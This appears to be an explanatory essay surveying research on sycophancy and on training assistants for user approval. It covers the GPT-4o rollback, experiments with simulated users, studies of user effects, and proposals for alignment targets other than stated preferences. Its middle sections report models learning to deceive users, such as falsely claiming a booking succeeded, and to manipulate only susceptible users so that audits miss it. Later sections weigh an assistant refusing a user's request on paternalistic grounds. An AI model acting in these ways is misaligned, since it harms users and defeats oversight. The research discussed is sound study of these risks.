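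Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response.

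That user trial was a weak check on the new reward signal. It measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model that had learned to get users' approval would tend to pass whether or not it had become more helpful.

After two days of watching feedback and internal data, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities. Neither account reports how people who liked the update reacted when OpenAI withdrew it.

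The incident is an example of a flattering measurement. Users in the trial may have reported their enjoyment accurately, but OpenAI treated that enjoyment as evidence that the model served them well. Neither account shows that the update changed what anyone valued.

### Training on simulated users

Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulations that training on approval could produce much worse behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process with the updated model.

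They tried this in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Hiding the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
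| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | The user does it and enjoys it | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement with the user's views | Agree with even extreme positions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking case, the simulated customer gave a good rating because of a false belief. In the therapy and politics cases, the user had the desire or opinion from the start, and the model earned approval by endorsing it. The users were software, so none of these cases could show that a real person's preferences had shifted.

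Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The susceptible users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent and gave better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from these cues. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

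Such behaviour is hard to detect by sampling. If 2% of conversations involve susceptible users, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance of missing them all. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the model to learn subtler manipulation.

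These experiments show that a model can learn to exploit an influence incentive, but not how often real users create one. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they call the setup in the third row of the table unrealistic. The GPT-4o update later confirmed that rewarding approval can contribute to sycophancy in a commercial assistant. But OpenAI describes a general change in the model's behaviour, so the update is not evidence of targeting.

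### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophantic advice affects people, and first measured how common it is. On average, eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

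The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that was either sycophantic or critical. The table shows how much sycophancy changed their average answers on seven-point scales.

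| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
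| Wish to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Among people advised about real conflicts, those who received sycophantic advice were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than those who received criticism, and about 13% more likely to say they would return to the assistant. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

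Participants trusted the advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but the advice affected their judgment of the conflict just as much. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's view. Participants often described the sycophantic assistants as objective or fair, so some may have mistaken agreement for an independent opinion.

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been without any advice. Also, nobody independent judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to think they had little to apologise for.

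These results mostly show a change in beliefs rather than in values. The man who missed the wedding may value his sister as much as ever and still not call her, because the assistant has persuaded him that he did nothing wrong. In the Reddit conflicts, where readers had agreed that the writer was at fault, the new belief was probably false. The higher quality ratings again overstate how good the advice was. A company that trained on them would reward advice that makes people less likely to apologise when they should.

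### Disempowerment in real conversations

An experiment with one conversation can't show how often assistants affect people in this way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper.

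They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Relying on an assistant does not by itself count as disempowerment. A person who lets satellite navigation choose her route may lose the ability to read a map, but she still gets where she wants to go.

Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, an assistant that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot creates severe potential for a distorted view of reality. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a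 message that Claude had drafted.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action that didn't fit her values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
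| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, at about 76 in every 100,000 conversations, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already thought. Outright fabrication was rare. Some users built elaborate stories of persecution, asked Claude whether they were right, and treated each confirmation as further proof. Others sent romantic or family messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

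The exact rates are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and a "moderate" case that the model rated "severe" would count as a success. They also examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who regretted Claude's advice and never returned to say so.

The potential for disempowerment was higher among users who were vulnerable, attached to Claude or inclined to treat it as an authority. An assistant that had learned to target susceptible users, like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations, would produce this pattern. But so would one that treats everyone alike, if vulnerable people more often ask it to confirm their fears or make their decisions.

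### What the ratings missed

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had acted or made a value judgment against her own values, and these users had often expressed regret. Ratings were above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Users can give a thumbs-down once they recognise a mistake, but someone who still believes a conspiracy theory may be grateful to the assistant for confirming it, so approval can be most misleading when a user is fully convinced of something false.

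People chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may also partly reflect a real wish to hand over decisions. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025, but a change in who gave ratings could have contributed.

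A reward model doesn't have to repeat this bias. The researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, and kept the 360 that did so most often. They then collected 32 answers to each and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose between them. The share of disempowering replies it chose barely changed as the number of available answers grew, whereas it would have risen if the reward model had favoured them. Training on broader criteria than users' approval seems to have avoided a strong preference for such replies, but it didn't make the reward model select against them.

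### Wanting an assistant and liking it

People can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, as can happen in addiction. Psychologists call the pleasure "liking" and the drive to seek it out "wanting". *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with assistants that act like friends.

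The researchers used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this vector. The warm versions' replies included jokes, claims to have emotions and expressions of interest in building a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,996 British adults to one version, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional subjects, and half discussed politics.

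In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that collected ratings only after a first conversation would therefore overestimate how much people would like a warm assistant a month later.

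The researchers measured wanting partly by asking participants each week whether they felt sad that their conversations were over. This sadness grew during the month, and it grew faster among people using the warm versions. On average, people with a warm assistant scored 6 points higher than people with a cold one.

About 23% of all participants became sadder to stop while liking their assistant less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. Most of these cases can't be due to warmth, because the figure includes people with cold assistants. The researchers estimate that about one more person joined this group for every 23 who talked to a warm assistant instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one more person for every 11 when emotional conversations with a warm assistant are compared with political conversations with a cold one.

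Participants' sadness at the end of a week is an imperfect measure of wanting. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the assistant and a paid daily activity. Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to their assistant at the end. Overall, 44% did, but the difference between the warm and cold versions was not statistically significant.

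Participants with warm assistants ended the month more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, which is a better sign of a preference shift. The difference was 5.8 points after adjusting for their answers before the trial. In a separate trial, a single conversation with a warm assistant had no detectable effect on this intention a month later. Daily conversations with a warm assistant therefore seem to have increased demand for AI companionship, which could benefit a company that sells it.

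Even this result could come from a change in belief. Participants with warm assistants became 4.9 points more likely to think that AI systems can actually be conscious. Someone who now thinks an assistant has feelings may want its company for that reason, even if what she looks for in a companion has not changed. The researchers also didn't follow participants after the month ended, so nobody knows whether the new intentions lasted.

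### The case for respecting what users like

A month with a warm assistant had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health, compared with a month with a cold one. This is a reason to doubt claims that such assistants cure loneliness, but it doesn't discredit people's enjoyment. We can take a football fan's loyalty seriously without evidence that her team improves her mental health. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good human relationships, so its fading doesn't mean that an attachment is unhealthy. However, their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, whereas friends usually hope to feel more understood over time.

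Many participants also showed no conflict between liking and wanting, with both increasing over the month for 45%. People felt worse more often after saying goodbye to the coldest version of the assistant (15.8%) than to the other versions (2.0% to 3.5%).

A company can respect users' taste for warmth without rewarding flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with tone, approval of people's actions affected whether they thought they were in the right, but a warm tone had no more effect than a machine-like one. An assistant can therefore tell the man kindly that he should apologise to his sister.

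Training can make warmth and sycophancy harder to separate. Kirk and colleagues meant their steering vector to change only how strongly the model sought a relationship. But when they tested it over a wider range than they used in the trial, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. A company that lets users choose between personalities, as OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update, would therefore need to check that the friendliest one still tells users when they are wrong.

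A user's approval of a gentle tone also deserves more weight than her approval of a falsehood. If she learned that her assistant was friendly because she had asked it to be, she would have no reason to change her rating. But a customer who gave a thumbs-up because the assistant said his flight was booked would withdraw it when he found out there was no booking.

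## Proposed targets other than expressed preferences

Approval is harder to interpret when a user has asked for two incompatible things. Suppose that in January a man tells his assistant to refuse if he asks it to order fast food. In March, he comes home from a late shift and asks it to order a burger and fries. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission on each delivery.

Both requests are stated preferences, so a system that aims to satisfy stated preferences needs another rule to choose between them. The simplest rule is to follow the latest request, which also earns the commission. Researchers have suggested several other targets.

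| Target | What the developer collects | Who or what judges | What the system optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences about preferences | Which of his own wants the user wishes to have | The user | Satisfaction of the wants he endorses |
| Earlier plans | Instructions he gives in advance | The user at an earlier time | Keeping to the plan |
| Structured values | What people pay attention to in hard choices, and why | People who compare values in a given situation | Choices that serve the values they think wisest |
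| Regulated change | Evidence of how his preferences and beliefs are changing | The user at the end of a period, within limits that designers set | His estimated well-being, within those limits |
| Role standards | Judgments of how a good assistant would behave | Everyone with a stake in the assistant | Compliance with the agreed standard |
| Aspirations | Results of the system's advice | Measurements that developers choose in advance | Success at the user's goal, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness |

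### Second thoughts and earlier plans

An assistant could aim at the man's preferences about his own preferences. If it asked him on a quiet afternoon and he said he wished he didn't want fast food, it would decline to order the burger. If he had accepted the craving, it would place the order. The experiment on ideal preferences comes closest to testing this approach. People in it thought they were better off with recommendations based on what they wanted to want.

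Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that corrections of this kind depend on judgments from outside the theory of preferences. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, or which conditions disqualify a choice, and a ranking of options can't determine either. The man might wish he didn't want burgers because he worries about his heart, or because an advert for diet pills made him ashamed of his weight. Asking whether he endorses the wish leads to the same regress as Friedman's example.

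A simpler rule is to give his earlier plan priority, so that the assistant refuses the burger. The time limits that participants set a day ahead in Allcott and colleagues' experiment worked much like this. The man can still change his mind if cancellations take effect the next day. If he cancels the January instruction tonight, he gets no burger tonight but can order one tomorrow.

Without some way out, an old plan can trap the person who made it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this danger with a mathematical model and simulations. Each simulated user has an assistant that keeps a running estimate *M* of his values *V* and updates it by

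*M*(t + 1) = (1 − λ) × *M*(t) + λ × *V*(t).

The assistant also influences him, pulling his values towards its estimate by α(*M* − *V*) at each step. Suppose, ignoring that pull, that the importance he gives to eating for pleasure rises from 0 to 10 and stays there. After ten updates, the estimate reaches about 6.5 with λ = 0.1, but only about 1 with λ = 0.01. At the slower rate, the assistant is still acting mostly on his old values, and its influence pulls him back towards them.

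Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, and find it a particular risk when the strength of the assistant's influence stays fixed while circumstances change. In their model, people also use an assistant more when its estimate matches their own values. A person and their assistant can therefore agree closely while both fail to keep up with changing circumstances. These results come from equations, so they show how lock-in could happen but don't measure how often it does.

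One could also weigh the views of his past, present and future selves together, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes. Suppose he rates tonight's burger −4 in January, +6 tonight and −3 tomorrow morning. With equal weights, the total is −1 and the assistant refuses to order it. If tonight's view counts double, the total is +5 and the assistant places the order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the weights are hard to justify, and that dividing someone into a series of selves ignores what makes him one person.

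### The reasons behind a request

Edelman and colleagues think a better target would be "thick models of value", structured records of what people care about and why. The structure is meant to separate lasting values from passing wants, fads and addictions. They consider a plain written principle too vague. When a student asks for help with a take-home exam, an assistant told to "be helpful" could give the answers, explain the ideas or refuse, and defend any of these as helpful.

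Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure that Oliver Klingefjord and others designed:

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Someone who starts by citing the Bible may end up caring whether the girl can talk to a mentor she trusts.
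2. The procedure keeps the considerations that matter to people in themselves. It drops slogans and anything that is only a means to something else.
3. Participants judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation.
4. Software combines these judgments into a graph and picks out the values that participants consider wisest.

A developer could then use the winning values to write or select an assistant's answers, but the procedure does not include that step. In the one trial that Edelman and colleagues report, 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. This is evidence that people accept the procedure, but not that an assistant trained on the results would give better advice.

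In an interview, the man might explain that heavy meals leave him too tired to play with his daughter in the morning, and that he also values eating with friends. The assistant could try to serve both values by suggesting something lighter when he is alone and ordering burgers when friends come round. It would then break the letter of his January instruction because of how it had interpreted his reasons.

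The other half of the proposal concerns institutions. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommender, a count of daily users for the company and quarterly revenue for investors. Edelman and colleagues argue that a good model of the user's values will achieve little unless companies, markets and regulators also respond to them.

### Limits on how a person may change

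Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that assistants will change what people want and try to regulate the course of that change. They build on Carroll and colleagues' decision process, in which the person's reward function can change, and add a separate record of her beliefs. The system estimates her well-being over a whole period and maximises it, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

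- *Inner coherence.* Her immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values should not stay in serious conflict with one another.
- *Reflective endorsement.* At the end of the period, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity.* The system should not increase the expected factual errors in beliefs that shape her preferences.
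- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these conditions "meta-preferences", but designers choose them as constraints, and a user may have quite different preferences about her own preferences.

The limit on influence is the easiest to make concrete. Let Δ(t) be the distance, at time *t*, between the preferences a person is likely to have with the system and those she would be likely to have under the baseline. The system must satisfy

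Σ Δ(t) ≤ *B*, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time *t*.

Suppose the man's taste for fast food would be 40 on a 100-point scale under the baseline, and *B* is a total of 200 points over 100 days. The assistant could keep his taste at 42 for all 100 days or raise it to 60 for ten of them, since each uses the whole budget. A δ below 20 rules out the second option. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits distance from the baseline. It therefore permits a sudden jump smaller than δ and forbids any drift beyond δ, however slow.

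These conditions apply more to a month of burger promotions than to tonight's order. Ordering conflicts with the man's longer-term commitment, but whether he endorses the order afterwards depends on when the period ends. He may be content at bedtime and regret it the next morning, and in a year he will probably have forgotten the meal.

Kanwal and Tran concede that how people would develop without intervention is a poor baseline when they are already on a harmful path, as in addiction. If the man already ordered burgers every night, this baseline would protect the habit. For education, they suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline instead. They criticise Full-Stack Alignment for offering no mechanism for training a system to meet its goals, but they also leave the distance measures, tolerances and baseline open, and they report no trial.

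### Standards that do not come from the user

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system's target should depend on its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. They argue that developers already do something like this. Annotators who compare two answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard rather than about what they want for themselves. An assistant would still learn each user's preferences, but the standard would determine how it used them.

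The good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe does not claim to be certain what a user wants, and it leaves hard choices to the user. It treats the user's values as something that can take priority over an immediate request. It lets those values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people. These ideals conflict in the burger case, because refusing may serve the man's values while letting him decide respects his autonomy. A more specific standard could resolve this conflict, for example by requiring the assistant to remind him of his January instruction and order only if he confirms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not test any such standard. Commercial assistants trained on judgments of helpfulness do not test one either, since nobody negotiated the criteria for helpfulness with everyone they affect.

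In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose fixing some standards in advance and aligning AI to human aspirations. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest assistants but reward flattering ones, so training should follow what people say they want. The system's objective would be competence at solving the user's actual problem, which developers would measure by results such as whether a business survives or a treatment works. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness would limit how the system may achieve those results.

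Kazeev and Phan measure results against a goal that the user chooses. The man's goal in January was to eat better, and tonight it is to eat a burger, so their objective does not determine which goal the assistant should serve. The limits they place on the assistant's behavior are more useful here. An assistant that scored well whenever he ate better might learn to tell him, falsely, that the restaurant had closed. Kazeev and Phan call this the paternalism loophole, and it is why they refuse to weigh honesty against good results. The assistant may remind him of his plan or openly refuse, but it may not lie about the restaurant. They report no trial of a system trained this way.

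### Can a company shape the new target?

One advantage of the January instruction as evidence is that it costs the company money, so if the company influenced him at all, it had reason to push him the other way. That would change if it also sold diet plans. The company can more easily influence his answers about which wants he endorses, because it can choose when to ask. He will probably answer a question about burgers differently just before dinner than just after it.

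Interviews carry a similar risk. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people discuss their values with a language model, it becomes hard to separate what they would have said on their own from suggestions they merely accepted. They make this criticism of unstructured text, but Moral Graph Elicitation also uses a model to conduct its interviews. A consistent format can filter out slogans, but it doesn't show whether the person or the model first suggested a value. Edelman and colleagues list as an open problem how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation.

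Kanwal and Tran's proposal limits influence directly, but a company could still use all the influence it allows in whichever direction was most profitable. A two-point shift is small for one man, but a company that caused it in every user would sell many more burgers. The endorsement condition also has the same problem as the final-reward objective that Carroll and colleagues examined, because the system has helped to form the person who endorses the result at the end.

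Companies could influence a role standard by lobbying the people who negotiate it or, more slowly, by changing what people expect. If every assistant promoted delivery services, users might come to think of such promotion as part of an assistant's job.

Results are the hardest target to influence by persuasion. Kazeev and Phan point out that a result, unlike a rater, cannot be flattered, and the man's blood pressure does not depend on how much he likes his assistant. A company could still choose a convenient measurement. It could also persuade him to adopt a goal that its products serve, then help him achieve it without deceiving him.

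### Who decides when people disagree?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its standards. On one account they mention, an agreement is fair if everyone gains relative to a fair starting point. On another, it must rest on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They would not simply count votes, so copyright holders could have a veto over a language model that could reproduce their stories, even though most users might enjoy it.

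If people can't agree, developers could estimate what they would have agreed to. When a system has little effect on anyone but its user, each user could instead have an assistant that follows their own standards. The burger mostly affects the man who eats it, so one user could have a strict assistant and another a lenient one. This resolves the disagreement between users, but not the conflict between the man's views in January and his views in March.

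Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values may endorse those values even in a fair negotiation. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. They also infer local preferences from the finding that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through personal connections. This evidence is weaker, because people can report that a practice is common and still resent it. Better evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

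Kazeev and Phan's own limits would not be open to a vote, though developers would publish them and let anyone challenge them. Critics may object that these limits also come from a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan answer that each limit can be checked against something other than people's preferences, as accuracy can be checked against the facts. This answer is convincing for accuracy but less so for competence, because somebody has to choose which results count. They allow for disagreement wherever no such check favours one side. How to weigh pleasure tonight against health later seems to be one of these questions, so under their proposal the user would decide.

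Moral Graph Elicitation lets participants decide by judging which values are wiser, and those whose values are judged less wise have to accept the result. Kanwal and Tran let whoever designs the system choose the tolerances and baseline. They argue that designers who state these choices openly at least open the choices to criticism.

### Why would a company adopt one?

If one assistant refuses to order a man a burger, he can use another, and the company behind the first loses its commission and perhaps a customer. Kazeev and Phan take this objection seriously and accept that users will abandon an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch. They therefore settle for standards somewhat higher than those of the surrounding society, under which the assistant would write the pitch but would not fabricate a testimonial.

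They also reply that companies which train on approval already treat the resulting sycophancy as a defect. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update supports this, though the company acted only after users found the update conspicuously flattering. A company has less reason to correct a mild bias that nobody notices. They add that the harm done by flattering systems may eventually change what the public and regulators demand. That is possible, but it gives a company little reason to act first.

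Some users would pay for limits on their own use, and participants in the time-limit experiment valued three more weeks of them at an average of $4.20. If the man ordered two burgers a week and the company earned $3 on each, it would make $18 over the same period. The comparison is rough because the products differ, but the amount users would pay for help with self-control may not cover what a company gives up by providing it.

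Edelman and colleagues propose an AI intermediary that would bargain for thousands of users at once and pay suppliers according to how much the users benefited by their own values. A gym, for example, would earn money when its members stayed fit, rather than from membership fees. The assistant's company would profit from refusing the burger if the intermediary paid it more than the lost commission. But a company paid according to a measure of benefit also gains by manipulating that measure, for instance by persuading the man that he feels more energetic than he does. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that finding a measure that resists manipulation is an open problem, and that such work is still mostly theoretical.

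A common rule could remove part of the competitive disadvantage. If every assistant had to honour limits that users set for themselves, no company would lose customers to a rival that ignored those limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even developers with a social mission have to raise capital, and they doubt that any developer will build a perfectly impartial system. They argue that negotiated norms require less benevolence, because well-designed institutions can deter developers from breaking them. Limits on influence like Kanwal and Tran's would probably need enforcement too, since they restrict a possible source of income.

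### The case for doing what people ask

There is a good argument for ordering the burger the man asked for. He is an adult buying a legal meal with his own money. Under every alternative, the assistant overrides his request because of an old instruction, an interpretation of his values or a committee's idea of a good assistant. He knows what he asked for and can complain if he doesn't get it, but he may find it much harder to correct a mistaken theory of what he values. Following requests also protects unusual tastes that a representative sample might judge unwise. And a company that claims to know its customers' deeper values can use that claim as an excuse to sell them things they didn't request. Sugden's defence of opportunity supports the same conclusion.

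But in January the man foresaw this evening and asked for help with it, so an assistant that ignores that request also sets aside a preference he expressed. The defence justifies the burger only if the latest request always takes priority, and under that rule nobody could ask for help resisting a later temptation.

A user's latest request is the easiest one for a company to prompt. If the assistant had sent a user a picture of a burger as he left work, obeying his order for one would protect him from other people's interference but not from the company's.

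Some of the alternatives include protections against paternalism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not want an assistant to pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard. Kazeev and Phan's rule against lying requires the assistant to be open about any refusal, so the man can argue with it or buy his dinner elsewhere. Letting him cancel his instruction, with the change taking effect a day later, would protect him further, because the assistant could hold him to his plan for one night at most.

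The charge of paternalism is much stronger when the user never asked for restraint. Suppose the man had given no instruction in January, and the assistant refused him the burger because it inferred from his searches about cholesterol that he ought to eat better. The assistant could not defend the refusal as something he had requested, and he would be right to resent it.
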